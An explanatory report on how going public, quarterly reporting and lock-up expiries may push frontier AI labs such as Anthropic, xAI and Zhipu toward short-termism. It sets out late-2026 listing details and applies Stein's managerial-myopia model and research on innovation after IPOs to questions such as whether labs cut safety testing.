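# Investor time horizons, private ownership and stock-market listings of frontier AI labs

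## What does it mean for an AI lab to go public, and which labs have done it?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. This work is expensive, mostly because of computing power, and for years the independent labs raised the money privately from venture funds, sovereign wealth funds and large technology firms. But in June 2026 SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that owns the lab xAI, sold shares to the general public, and Anthropic did the same in November. Each sale was the largest of its kind on record at the time. OpenAI and several Chinese labs also plan to go public.

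A listing changes who owns a company and how long those owners plan to hold their shares. Economists have argued for decades about whether it also causes managerial myopia, or short-termism, in which managers give up long-run value to improve results or the share price soon. In most industries, short-termism harms mainly the company and its shareholders. A lab that hurries can also cause external harm, which is damage to other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model that the lab tested too briefly. This raises the question of whether listing and quarterly reporting push a lab to move faster, and take more risk, than private ownership does.

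### What changes at an IPO

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. In the United States, the company first files a prospectus on Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prospectus describes the business, its finances, who controls it and what could go wrong. Investment banks acting as underwriters then collect orders and agree a price with the company. Anthropic (2026) made its filing public on 26 October. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share, but the price a day later was $83.

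A private company largely chooses its shareholders, and US law mostly limits them to funds, companies and wealthy individuals. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in a listed company. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO shares for retail investors. Once its shares are trading, a company has no say over who buys them or over the investor horizon, which is how long a holder expects to keep a stake before needing or wanting to sell it. Holding periods will range from an afternoon to decades.

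Once a lab is listed, its price also changes by the second during trading, while a private lab gets a new valuation when it raises money, which may be months apart. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a funding round in May 2026, and the next price that outsiders could rely on came with the IPO. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and closed at $97, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). With roughly 13.4 billion shares, that fall reduced the company's value by more than $190 billion in one session. Smaller labs' share prices can move even more sharply. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax, both listed in Hong Kong, rose by about 20% and 18% during a single day, 27 November (每日经济新闻, *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强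 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%*, 2026).

Going public also means publishing results regularly. Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists quarterly disclosure among the things the IPO brought to SpaceX. Every quarter, investors see revenue, costs and profit or loss, and compare them with the average forecast from analysts at banks and research firms. A company's shares can fall even when it grows by half, if analysts expected more. Many companies also publish their own forecasts, which become public targets for their managers. Hong Kong's main board requires results only every half-year, so Zhipu and MiniMax face less of this pressure than Anthropic does.

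Going public also changes when staff and early backers can sell their shares. Employees of a private lab may hold valuable shares, but they can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale. After an IPO, they can sell on the exchange once their lock-up ends. A lock-up is a promise by existing holders not to sell for a set period, made because many insiders selling at once can depress the share price. *Shares Eligible For Future Sale*, a drafting guide from the law firm Cooley, tells companies to explain this risk to investors.

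Anthropic's lock-up comes off in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) took the schedule from the prospectus:

- Up to 315 million shares held by staff, former staff, and directors and officers other than the founders became saleable on the first day of trading. At that day's closing price they were worth about $30 billion.
- Further batches of 303 million to 353 million shares follow on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February.
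- Another 1.7 billion come free on the second full trading day after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026, and more follow about every two weeks after each later earnings report.

Staff as a group could sell at most a tenth of their locked-up holdings early, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), so most of their wealth still depends on prices in 2027. Many insiders will be able to sell just after the market has reacted to an earnings report, which gives them a personal reason to care how the results look. None of them has to sell, and some may hold their shares for years.

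Nearly all the money from Anthropic's IPO went to the company rather than to early investors cashing out. Existing holders sold 23.6 million shares, about 2% of the total. A listing also makes it easier for a company to raise more money later. In July 2026, Zhipu, which had only recently listed, sought another HK$31.4 billion (about US$4 billion) by selling new shares (Cao, 2026, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*). Its share price rose even though new shares dilute existing ones.

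### What counts as speed

"Faster" is too vague to test, but it can refer to three measurable things: the time between model releases, the time a lab spends testing a model before release, and the growth of its spending on computing power.

The gap between model releases is the easiest to measure because release dates are public, but it is also easy to misread. Each lab decides what counts as a new model, and frequent small updates can look like haste when they are routine. The count also leaves out any powerful model that a lab keeps for internal use.

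Testing time bears most directly on the worry about safety. Suppose a lab has a model ready four weeks before the end of a quarter, and its testers ask for six weeks. If the lab agrees, the sales move to the next quarter and the company may miss analysts' forecast. If it refuses, outsiders may not find out, because labs seldom publish when testing began. Even a documented cut in testing time doesn't necessarily mean less thorough testing, since automated tests can do in days what once took weeks.

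A listed company has to account for its spending on computing power, so the data on it get better after an IPO, but they are hard to interpret. An IPO brings in a great deal of cash, which labs raise largely to buy computing power; SpaceX named AI computing among the uses of its proceeds. A jump in spending after a listing may therefore show only that the lab has more money. Short-termism could even reduce this spending, because heavy investment lowers this year's profit and a manager worried about the share price has a reason to trim it. The same pressure could shorten a lab's testing and shrink its computing budget, so a single judgment about "speed" that combined the two would miss both effects.

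Private labs also face pressure. They race rivals to release models, and they need progress to show investors before the next funding round. A useful comparison of listed and private labs therefore covers the pressures on both.

### Who owns the labs in December 2026

| Lab | Main owners | Status | Start of trading and sum raised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Inside a listed company | Google listed in 2004 |
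| Meta's AI labs | Meta | Inside a listed company | Facebook, now Meta, listed in 2012 |
| xAI | SpaceX | Inside a newly listed company | 12 June 2026; $75 billion, later $85.7 billion |
| Anthropic | Technology companies, funds, founders, staff, public shareholders | Listed | 19 November 2026; $81.3 billion, later $93.5 billion |
| Zhipu and MiniMax | Early backers and public shareholders | Listed in Hong Kong | Before July 2026 |
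| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation, Microsoft, funds, staff | Private | Expected in the first half of 2027 |
| Moonshot | Funds and Chinese technology companies | Private | Reported target: early 2027 |
| DeepSeek | Its founder, commercial investors, a state fund | Private | Reported target: second quarter of 2027 at the earliest |

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI labs have been owned by publicly traded companies for years. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, a decade after its own IPO, and Facebook set up its AI research group in 2013, the year after it went public. Both parent companies earn most of their revenue from advertising, so a late model is unwelcome news for Alphabet's shareholders but does not determine the company's quarterly results.

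xAI also went public as part of a larger company, SpaceX, which acquired it in February 2026. GovConWire noted before the offering that most of the combined company's revenue comes from Starlink, its satellite internet service. SpaceX sold about 555.6 million shares at $135 on 11 June, raising $75 billion. According to WNYC's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, the previous record was the $29.4 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019. Trading began on 12 June at $150, 11% above the offer price, according to CBS News' *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026).

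Reports of the two big American offerings give different but correct totals, depending on whether they count the extra shares sold under the underwriters' option. This option, called the greenshoe, normally lets underwriters buy up to 15% more shares from the company at the offer price. They sell the extra shares at the outset. If the price then falls, they can buy shares in the market to cover what they sold, which supports the price. If it rises, they use the option. SpaceX's underwriters exercised the full option, and the company's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) put the final proceeds at about $85.7 billion.

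Anthropic priced its IPO on 18 November, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). Two days later, after the underwriters used the full greenshoe, it reported that the IPO had sold 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Alongside the IPO, it sold another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. These are strategic investors, meaning that they invest partly for business reasons. Google, for example, also sells computing power to Anthropic.

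The public bought about 8.4% of Anthropic in its IPO, according to MarketWatch's calculation from the prospectus. Non-voting shares, held mainly by strategic partners, made up about 42% of the company. Day traders and index funds therefore set the share price while owning only a small part of the company, and the founders and a trust control it. Anthropic is still the clearest American case to watch, because it has no advertising or satellite business to offset a bad quarter for its models, and because it was a frontier lab for years before it listed, so it can be compared before and after the listing.

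Zhipu and MiniMax went public earlier, on a much smaller scale. According to *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026), the lock-ups on their shares were ending in July 2026, at the start of a record wave of lock-up expiries in Hong Kong. Both companies depend on their models much as Anthropic does, and their insiders have already been through the stage that Anthropic's insiders are entering.

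Among the private labs, OpenAI expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Moonshot, the Beijing lab behind the Kimi models, may list first. Osawa, in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, relayed a Chinese report that it had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing. In October, 金融界's *月之暗面冲刺港股，智谱、MiniMax深度回调，大模型的“稀缺性溢价”还能撑多久？* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had closed its last private round at a valuation of about $50 billion and hoped to raise up to $5 billion in the first quarter of 2027. It was valued at $300 million in 2023. Moonshot has also considered a second listing in Shanghai, which Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributed to its need for cash and the queue of companies waiting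 to list in Hong Kong.

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised $7.4 billion. According to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China's AI IPO Rush* (2026), DeepSeek reportedly raised the money because it needed to keep researchers whom rivals were trying to hire, and it offered them stock options. Options are worth more to employees who can one day sell the shares, and DeepSeek now aims to list on the STAR market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies.

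## How can concern for the share price distort a manager's decisions?

In theory, a share price reflects all the profits that investors expect a company to make, however distant. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on research, and investors believe the research will bring in profits worth $3 billion in today's money, though none will arrive for five years. The company's value should rise by $2 billion as soon as they learn of the project. A trader who sells next week then gains as much per share as a pension fund that holds for all five years. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that even shareholders with the shortest holding periods benefit when a company modernises, because they don't have to wait for the investment to pay off. So it isn't obvious why a listing should shorten anyone's horizon.

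Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, argued that concern for the share price can distort decisions even when investors are rational and aren't fooled. In Stein's model, managers who care about today's price give up good investments, and the more they care, the more they give up. Some economists concluded instead that concern for the share price doesn't distort decisions. Michael Jensen, a finance professor, argued in 1986 that managers behave myopically when they own too little stock, when their pay rewards accounting profit, or when they misunderstand what moves share prices. On that view, managers should care more about the share price.

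### Why managers inflate earnings that fool nobody

In Stein's model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts up or down over the years, and a temporary part, which is luck. Nobody, including the managers, can see the two separately. When earnings are high, investors reasonably take this partly as a sign of better years ahead, so the share price rises.

Managers can also raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, which Stein calls borrowing. A company might spend less on looking after its customers, or charge high prices now and lose market share later. This isn't accounting fraud, because the money really does come in this year. The first dollars borrowed cost the company little, because managers start by dropping projects that barely earn its required return. They then have to drop better projects, so each further dollar costs more than the last. The company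 is worth most when managers borrow nothing from future earnings.

Stein also assumes that outsiders can't see the borrowing and that managers care partly about today's share price, for instance because they sell some of their shares each year and keep the rest.

If investors trusted managers not to borrow from future earnings, a manager who secretly did so to add a dollar to current earnings would get full credit for it in the share price. Investors can work this out, so they estimate how much managers have borrowed and subtract it before valuing the company. They can't tell which managers have borrowed, so they make the same deduction for all of them, and an honest manager would look like one with a worse business. Managers therefore borrow as much as investors expect. The company loses good projects, and its share price ends up no higher than the company is worth. Stein compares the situation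 to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be happier if managers didn't inflate earnings and investors didn't suspect them of it, but if investors stopped being suspicious, managers would start inflating.

### A worked illustration

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how quickly the damage grows. Let b be the hidden borrowing, in billions of dollars. It adds b to earnings now and costs the company b + b²/2 later, for a net loss of b²/2. Each extra dollar of reported earnings raises the company's market value by k dollars. The manager puts weight a on today's market value and weight 1 − a on long-run value.

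Borrowing then brings the manager a gain of akb and a loss of (1 − a)b²/2. One more dollar of borrowing adds ak to the gain and (1 − a)b to the loss. The manager stops where the two are equal:

b = ak/(1 − a)

With k = 5, the results are:

| Weight on today's price (a) | Hidden borrowing (b), $ billion | Wasted value (b²/2), $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
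| 0.3 | 2.14 | 2.30 |

Tripling the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 almost quadruples the borrowing and multiplies the waste by about fifteen.

With the same numbers, a manager does worse by reporting honestly. Take a company that would earn $10 billion without any borrowing, run by a manager with a = 0.3. Investors expect its reported earnings to be inflated by $2.14 billion, so they subtract that amount from whatever it reports. If it reports $12.14 billion, they value it on the true $10 billion. If the manager borrows nothing and reports $10 billion, they value it on $7.86 billion, which lowers its market value by about $10.7 billion. At a weight of 0.3, avoiding that fall is worth $3.2 billion to the manager, while the waste from borrowing counts for only $1.6 billion, so the manager borrows.

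A value of 5 for k is reasonable in Stein's model, where k is the share of an earnings surprise that investors expect to last, divided by the discount rate. If investors expect half of a surprise to last and discount at 10% a year, an extra dollar of earnings today leads them to expect another 50 cents every year from now on, which is worth $5.

Stein's equation gives a somewhat stronger distortion than the illustration because its managers also receive this year's earnings as a dividend. In the same notation, with r for the discount rate, managers keep borrowing until the last dollar borrowed costs the company (1 + r)(1 + ak)/(1 − a) next year. With a 10% discount rate and k = 5, a manager who ignores the share price stops when that cost reaches $1.10. A manager with a = 0.1 stops at $1.83 and therefore turns down any hidden investment that returns less than 83%.

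Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment, but given this high hurdle, the rises don't show that managers are investing enough. A popular argument, made by Jensen, is that the rises show investors value the long run, so rational managers have no reason to cut investment to please them. Stein accepts that investors value the long run but rejects the conclusion about managers. If myopic managers approve only exceptionally good projects, investors should welcome each one announced, but the announcements give them no information about the projects that managers turned down.

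### What makes the pressure stronger or weaker

The weight a covers any reason managers care about today's share price. One reason is that they are selling their own shares, which applies to Anthropic's insiders as their lock-up ends. Another is that their pay is linked to the share price.

Managers also have more reason to care about the share price when their company needs to raise money. If it must issue new shares next year, a low price will force it to sell a larger stake to raise the same cash. Stein therefore treats financial slack, meaning cash or income that lets a company invest without issuing shares, as protection against myopia. This complicates the comparison between listed and private labs. The cash from Anthropic's IPO should let it delay its next share sale, while a private lab that needs another funding round soon may care a great deal about how its latest numbers look.

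In that case, the distortion depends on how much investors can learn about the company. Stein notes that managers have less need to impress outsiders through the share price when their capital comes from well-informed suppliers, such as the banks in a Japanese industrial group. A private investor who can question a lab's researchers may be similarly well informed, while one who joins a crowded funding round after a short presentation may know little more than a public shareholder.

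The pressure also depends on k, or how much investors infer from current results. Stein borrows a formula from the economist Bengt Holmström for the share of an earnings surprise that investors should expect to last. That share is about 62% if lasting and temporary shocks to earnings have the same variance, and 27% if the variance of lasting shocks is a tenth that of temporary ones.

This is why young companies can lose money for years and still have high share prices. Their value depends on products that don't exist yet, so this quarter's profit is a poor guide to it. Stein reports a joke among analysts of technology start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." In the illustration, lowering k from 5 to 1 cuts the waste at a = 0.3 from $2.30 billion to $0.09 billion. A lab whose value depends mostly on future models may face little pressure over its earnings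 at first, and more as its business matures.

Being part of a larger company can help or hurt a lab's long-term work. Alphabet's advertising business generates cash that Google DeepMind can use, which reduces the need to sell shares. But investors learn a lot from a mature business's current earnings, so managers have more reason to protect those earnings and may cut the lab's long-term work to do so. Stein makes this argument about a biotechnology company that joins a mature one, and concludes that the two may do better as separate companies. The argument also applies to xAI, since SpaceX earns most of its revenue from Starlink.

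Stein offers one suggestive case, the chipmaker Analog Devices. In the early 1980s it invested in small technology firms whose losses did not appear in its income statement. In 1985 a change in accounting rules forced it to include those losses. Its new investments in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then partly recovered to $6.1 million in 1987, while its in-house research budget kept growing. The timing fits the theory, but a single company could have had other reasons to cut back.

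### Visible building and hidden care

In Stein's model, managers cut investment because outsiders can't see it. He excludes new factories, which investors can easily identify, and expects companies to be least likely to cut spending on plant and equipment. But managers can also invest too much when investors can see the investment.

Bebchuk and Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment in Long-Term Projects*, modeled managers who care about the share price in the short term as well as the long term. If investors can't see how much a company puts into long-run projects, managers invest too little, as in Stein's model. If investors can see the amount but not how productive the projects are, managers invest too much.

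Overinvestment happens because investors treat spending as a signal. A company with excellent opportunities has good reason to spend heavily, so investors take heavy spending as a sign of excellent opportunities. This gives managers with ordinary projects a reason to spend more, to make those projects look better than they are, and managers with excellent projects may then have to spend more than is most profitable to stand out.

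Spending on data centres, for example, is easy for outsiders to see but hard for them to judge. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, collected the 2026 capital spending plans that five companies gave investors: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. Anyone can compare these figures within minutes of an earnings report, but nobody outside the companies, and perhaps nobody inside, knows what the data centres will earn in 2030. Similarly, everyone sees a model's launch date and benchmark scores, but it takes much longer to learn whether customers will stay.

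The depth of safety testing is probably closer to Stein's hidden investment, though this is an assumption and won't hold equally for every lab. Labs publish safety reports on major models, and outside evaluators test some of those models. But a shareholder can't easily tell from a report whether the testers had enough time, or which experiments they dropped to meet a launch date. The accounts don't help much either, because the main costs of testing are delayed sales and spending on salaries and computing time, which other research also requires.

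Skipping two weeks of tests is then borrowing in Stein's sense. The lab gets two more weeks of revenue this quarter but accepts a higher chance of a costly failure later. If no failure follows, its results look like those of a lab that tested fully and had a good quarter. The illustration understates the problem here, because b²/2 covers only the company's own losses, not harm to others.

Together, the two models predict that a lab under this kind of pressure would do more of the work investors can see and less of the work they can't, rather than speed up all its work. It would spend more on computing power than is profitable and shorten its testing. It would also release AI models more often if investors treated launches as evidence of progress. But it might neglect basic research that could make later AI models much better, since outsiders can't see that either. The lab would look fast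 for a few quarters, but neglecting this research could slow its progress over the long run.

The distinction also affects what disclosure can achieve. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2023), in *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment*, argue that managers underinvest because the share price reflects the value of their projects imperfectly, and that the problem is worst when investors' information covers a different period from the projects' cash flows. Better long-term information led companies with long-term projects to invest more. By that reasoning, a lab that let outsiders see how it tests would gain less by testing less thoroughly. But Bebchuk and Stole's result suggests that if a lab published only the hours or dollars it spent on safety, investors would see the amount but not the quality of the work, and the lab might run many impressive-looking tests that find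 little.

### When investors punish spending

Overbuilding supports a company's share price only as long as investors read heavy spending as good news. In October 2026 some investors stopped doing so. Meta reported revenue and adjusted earnings above analysts' forecasts on 21 October, but its shares fell 7% the next day, according to Phillips's *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (2026). The company had raised the low end of its 2026 capital spending forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion. It had also spent $2.12 billion more cash in the quarter than its operations brought in, compared with a surplus of $10.63 billion a year earlier. SpaceX's shares fell 9% on 22 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Steep bill for AI buildout punishes Meta, other tech favourites* (2026).

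Besides the spending, the bad news included a new class of non-voting shares that Meta could sell to raise money, diluting existing holders. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez links that fall partly to fears about AI spending, but a weak forecast from the chipmaker Intel also contributed. Even so, a manager watching the share price that month would have had a reason to announce a smaller data centre.

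*Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008) helps to explain such reversals. In its model, managers divide their effort between increasing sales and improving profit margins, and investors try to judge the managers' ability from the results. Investors learn most from whatever the managers are working hardest on, just as a teacher learns little about a pupil's talent from a subject the pupil hasn't studied. If investors believe that a company is pursuing growth, they pay more attention to sales, which gives managers a reason to keep pursuing growth. Similarly, if investors believe that the company is cutting costs, they pay more attention to margins, which gives managers a reason to keep cutting costs.

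The paper's formulas show how large the difference can be. Suppose both strategies are equally productive, managers' ability varies as much as luck does, and half of any lucky result carries over to the next period. When investors expect a growth strategy, an unexpected dollar of sales adds 75 cents to the share price before discounting, and an unexpected dollar of margin adds 50 cents. When they expect cost-cutting, the two figures are reversed.

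A company therefore stays with growth too long, because easing off would disappoint investors who are watching sales. When it finally switches to cutting costs, it does so too abruptly. Aghion and Stein's example is Amazon. Analysts valued it almost entirely on growth until about the end of 1999, and later turned to costs and profits. Jeff Bezos, its founder, told shareholders that the company had spent four years focused on growth and just under two years focused almost exclusively on lowering costs.

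Concern for the share price can therefore lead a lab to speed up building in one year and slow it down in the next. In both years, managers have a reason to cut testing that investors can't see, because it delays sales when investors are watching growth and uses staff and computing time when they are watching margins. So a cut to data-centre spending would be weak evidence that a lab had become more careful.

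Cutting research after a fall in the share price may be a costly way for a healthy company to reassure investors. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2026) models companies whose market value has just fallen sharply. Managers who know that the trouble is temporary cut investment to raise earnings and show investors that the company is sound, while companies with strong fundamentals don't need to prove it. The evidence comes from a 2003 scandal over mutual fund trading, which pushed down the prices of shares that the implicated funds held. Companies in which those funds owned more were more likely to meet or narrowly beat forecasts by cutting research and development, and these cuts were associated with better long-run performance.

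### Takeovers and speculative shareholders

*Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (Stein, 1988) describes another source of pressure. When shareholders know less than managers do, temporarily low earnings can leave the shares undervalued, and a buyer may then take over the company at a price that is bad for its owners. Managers who fear this try to keep earnings up, even if doing so harms the company later. The size of the effect depends on what shareholders believe, how much inside information the potential buyer has, and how badly managers want to stay in control.

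The threat of a hostile takeover matters less for the big American labs. The founders and a trust control Anthropic, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, so a hostile buyer could not take over either company just by offering public shareholders a good price. But a lab that is safe from takeover can still need to sell shares or keep staff whose wealth depends on the share price.

In the models so far, short-termism hurts the company's own shareholders, but in a model by Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong (2006), current shareholders want it. Investors disagree about what the company is worth, and pessimists find it hard to sell short (to borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less), so the price mainly reflects the optimists' views. Existing shareholders can profit by selling to someone even more optimistic, so they reward managers for short-term performance that will attract such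 a buyer. According to Aghion and Stein, the founders in this model choose short-horizon incentives because they plan to sell soon themselves. *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2021) provides empirical support for the theory.

A newly listed lab fits at least part of this description. Investors disagree widely about what AI will earn, and early backers who have waited years for an IPO may want to sell once their lock-up ends. Buyers who overpay bear most of the cost, so the existing owners have little reason to correct the problem. The model applies less well to a lab whose founders keep control and hold most of their shares for the long term.

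### Can pay and reputation offset the effect?

A company that knows about these incentives can try to remove them, most simply by paying managers in shares that they can't sell for many years. This brings *a*, the weight managers put on the current share price, close to zero. The economist Piccolo points out that the models of Stein and of Bebchuk and Stole both take the link between a manager's pay and the share price as given, although companies choose it.

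Aghion and Stein argue that a company may do best by letting managers sell some shares early, even though this leads to some short-termism. Managers need to own shares, or they may neglect the dull work of looking after the company's assets. But managers sometimes need cash urgently, and shares they can't sell are worth little to them then, so such shares are a poor incentive. Aghion and Stein note that executive stock options typically run for ten years, but executives can exercise all of them after four or five. That is much longer than a quarter, but a lab's decisions might matter for decades.

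Reputation could also help. A chief executive who expects to report results for another ten years has something to lose by inflating them now, and investors may learn to trust a company that never inflates its results. This only works if investors can eventually tell what the manager did. In Stein's model they can't, because a poor year caused by earlier borrowing looks just like bad luck. Investors would find out sooner that a lab had neglected its customers than that it had cut its safety tests, because rare failures may not show up for years and a careful lab can suffer one too.

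Some researchers doubt that short-termism is a serious problem. Piccolo describes sceptics who believe that companies choose sensible horizons and that share prices reflect those choices. One sceptic, Kaplan, argued in 2017 that critics had warned about short-termism for years but that the long-term evidence did not support them. Another, Roe, called the problem imaginary in 2018.

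## Do companies invest and innovate differently once they are listed?

Stein and the sceptics disagree about how listed companies behave, and researchers can test this by following companies through an IPO. Patents make this possible because private companies file them too. Economists often judge a patent by how many later patents cite it, since a widely cited patent is one that other inventors have built on. Shai Bernstein (2017), in *Innovator's Dilemma*, tracked these citations for American technology companies and found that their patents' quality fell steadily for five years after they went public. But it had already been falling for two years before, so the IPO can't have caused the whole decline.

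### Companies choose when to list

Companies tend to go public at a good moment. Bernstein (2011), in a draft of *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, found that in the three years before they filed, companies that went public had produced patents with 89% more citations than comparable patents. A company that lists just after a breakthrough would probably look less innovative a few years later even if it had stayed private.

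Share prices also affect when companies go public. In *Gaming the IPO Window*, Swedroe summarises a study that matched each of 132,411 private companies with the five listed companies whose businesses were most similar. When those listed companies looked one standard deviation more overvalued than usual, the private company's chance of going public was 9% above average.

The bias can also make listing appear to increase research. *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by three economists who studied US tax returns, reports that research made up a larger share of companies' investment after an IPO. The economists acknowledge that the listing may not be the cause, because a company about to expand its research may go public to pay for it.

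A before-and-after comparison can therefore make listing look better or worse than it is. If Anthropic's models improve more slowly in 2028 than in 2026, that alone won't show that the IPO was the cause.

### Companies that withdrew at the last moment

The ideal way to test how listing affects companies would be to choose at random which ones list. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) instead uses the period between a company's first filing and the sale of its shares, when the company is still seeking investors and can withdraw. About a fifth of American filers do. The 2011 draft covers 1,488 companies that went public and 323 that withdrew. All of them held patents and filed between 1985 and 2003.

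Companies that withdrew their filings make a better comparison than private companies in general, because they had reached the same stage and also wanted to list. But some may have withdrawn because their prospects were poor. Bernstein therefore looked at how the Nasdaq index moved in the two months after each filing. Companies often withdraw when the market falls, and whether it falls just after a particular company files is largely luck.

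Bernstein explains the method with three types of company, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose that strong, middling and weak companies would score 3, 2 and 1 for patent quality if they stayed private, and that listing lowers any company's score by 1. Strong companies always list, weak ones always withdraw, and middling ones list only if the Nasdaq rises.

| Type of company | Score if the Nasdaq rises | Score if the Nasdaq falls |
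| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 2 (lists) | 2 (lists) |
| Middling | 1 (lists) | 2 (withdraws) |
| Weak | 1 (withdraws) | 1 (withdraws) |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.67 |

Companies that list score 1.67 on average and those that withdraw score 1.33, so listing seems to improve patents even though it harms them. The right comparison is between companies that file before the market rises and those that file before it falls, and the first group scores 0.33 less. The market changes the decision of only one company in three, so listing must lower that company's score by three times as much, or one full point.

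The real data show a similar pattern. In the 2011 draft, simply comparing companies that listed with those that withdrew shows almost no difference in patent quality, while the Nasdaq method shows a large fall.

The method works only if the Nasdaq affects a company's later patents solely through the decision to list. This could fail if a falling index also meant worse prospects for technology. To guard against that, Bernstein compared companies that filed to go public in the same year, and measured each patent against others from the same year and field. Bernstein also found that Nasdaq movements just after companies had made their decision didn't predict the quality of later patents.

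In the published paper, going public reduced citations per patent by 40% over five years, compared with about 50% in the draft. The number of patents didn't change. Companies' best patents got worse too, so they hadn't simply added minor patents to their usual output. They also worked in a narrower range of technologies.

The difference became clear only from the second year after filing. On that timetable, a similar effect at Anthropic would not appear before late 2027, although AI research moves faster than most of the work in Bernstein's sample.

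Part of the decline came from changes among the inventors. Going public made them about 18% more likely to leave, and those who left listed companies had been producing more widely cited patents than those who stayed. Many of them started new companies, so their ideas weren't necessarily lost. The quality of patents by inventors who stayed fell by 48%. Listed companies also hired more new inventors, which made up for some of the loss.

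The listed companies also bought inventions. In the draft, the share of them that made an acquisition rose from 9% in the three years before the IPO to 66% in the five years after it. Among companies that withdrew their IPOs, the share rose from 10% to 24%. Acquired patents made up almost a third of the listed companies' portfolios and were better than those the companies produced themselves.

Patent quality also fell at software companies, where selling a new product costs less, and at companies that had said in their prospectuses that they were raising money for innovation. This counts against one of several explanations Bernstein considered, that a company with new money turns from inventing to selling because it can now afford factories and a sales network.

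Pressure from the share price fits the evidence better. A chief executive who also chairs the board is harder to remove, and so has less to fear from a low share price. At companies with such a chief executive, patent quality fell less and inventors were less likely to leave.

Bernstein couldn't rule out that sudden wealth also played a part. After an IPO, inventors can sell their shares, and they own a smaller stake in any later breakthrough. This matters when comparing listed and private labs, because a private lab could make its staff just as rich by arranging large share sales, without publishing quarterly results.

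The 40% figure is also an imperfect guide to AI labs. Companies that withdrew did not receive the money from an IPO, so the figure combines the effects of new owners and new cash. It also describes only companies like the middling ones in the example, whose decision depended on the market. Anthropic may not have been one of them. It went ahead despite the sharp fall in technology shares on 30 October, four days after it made its filing public. A one-day fall is a weaker test than a two-month slump, but a lab that needs so much capital might have listed in almost any market. However, Bernstein found similar effects after extreme market moves, which affect the decisions of a wider range of companies.

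### Spending on machines, wells and research

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, studied spending rather than patents. They obtained the accounts of about 99,000 private American companies for 2001 to 2011 and matched listed companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies' annual investment in buildings and equipment averaged 6.8% of total assets, compared with 3.7% for the listed ones.

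Private companies also responded more than listed ones to new opportunities, measured mainly by sales growth. When sales grew 10 percentage points faster, a private company raised its investment by about 1.2% of its assets, and a listed company by about 0.3%. When a state cut its corporate tax rate, private companies there invested more, while listed companies barely reacted.

Another possible reason for this gap, besides short-termism, is that managers of listed companies prefer to avoid difficult decisions. Asker and colleagues therefore tested a prediction specific to models like Stein's, in which managers have more reason to cut investment when the share price reacts strongly to earnings (a high k in the earlier illustration). In industries where share prices didn't react to earnings news, listed and private companies responded equally to investment opportunities. The more share prices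 reacted, the less listed companies responded, while private companies' response was the same across industries. This is some of the best evidence that Stein's mechanism operates in practice.

The researchers also followed companies that went public without raising new money, so only their ownership changed. These companies invested less after listing than in the five years before. New money can't explain the drop, but the timing might, because these companies also chose when to list.

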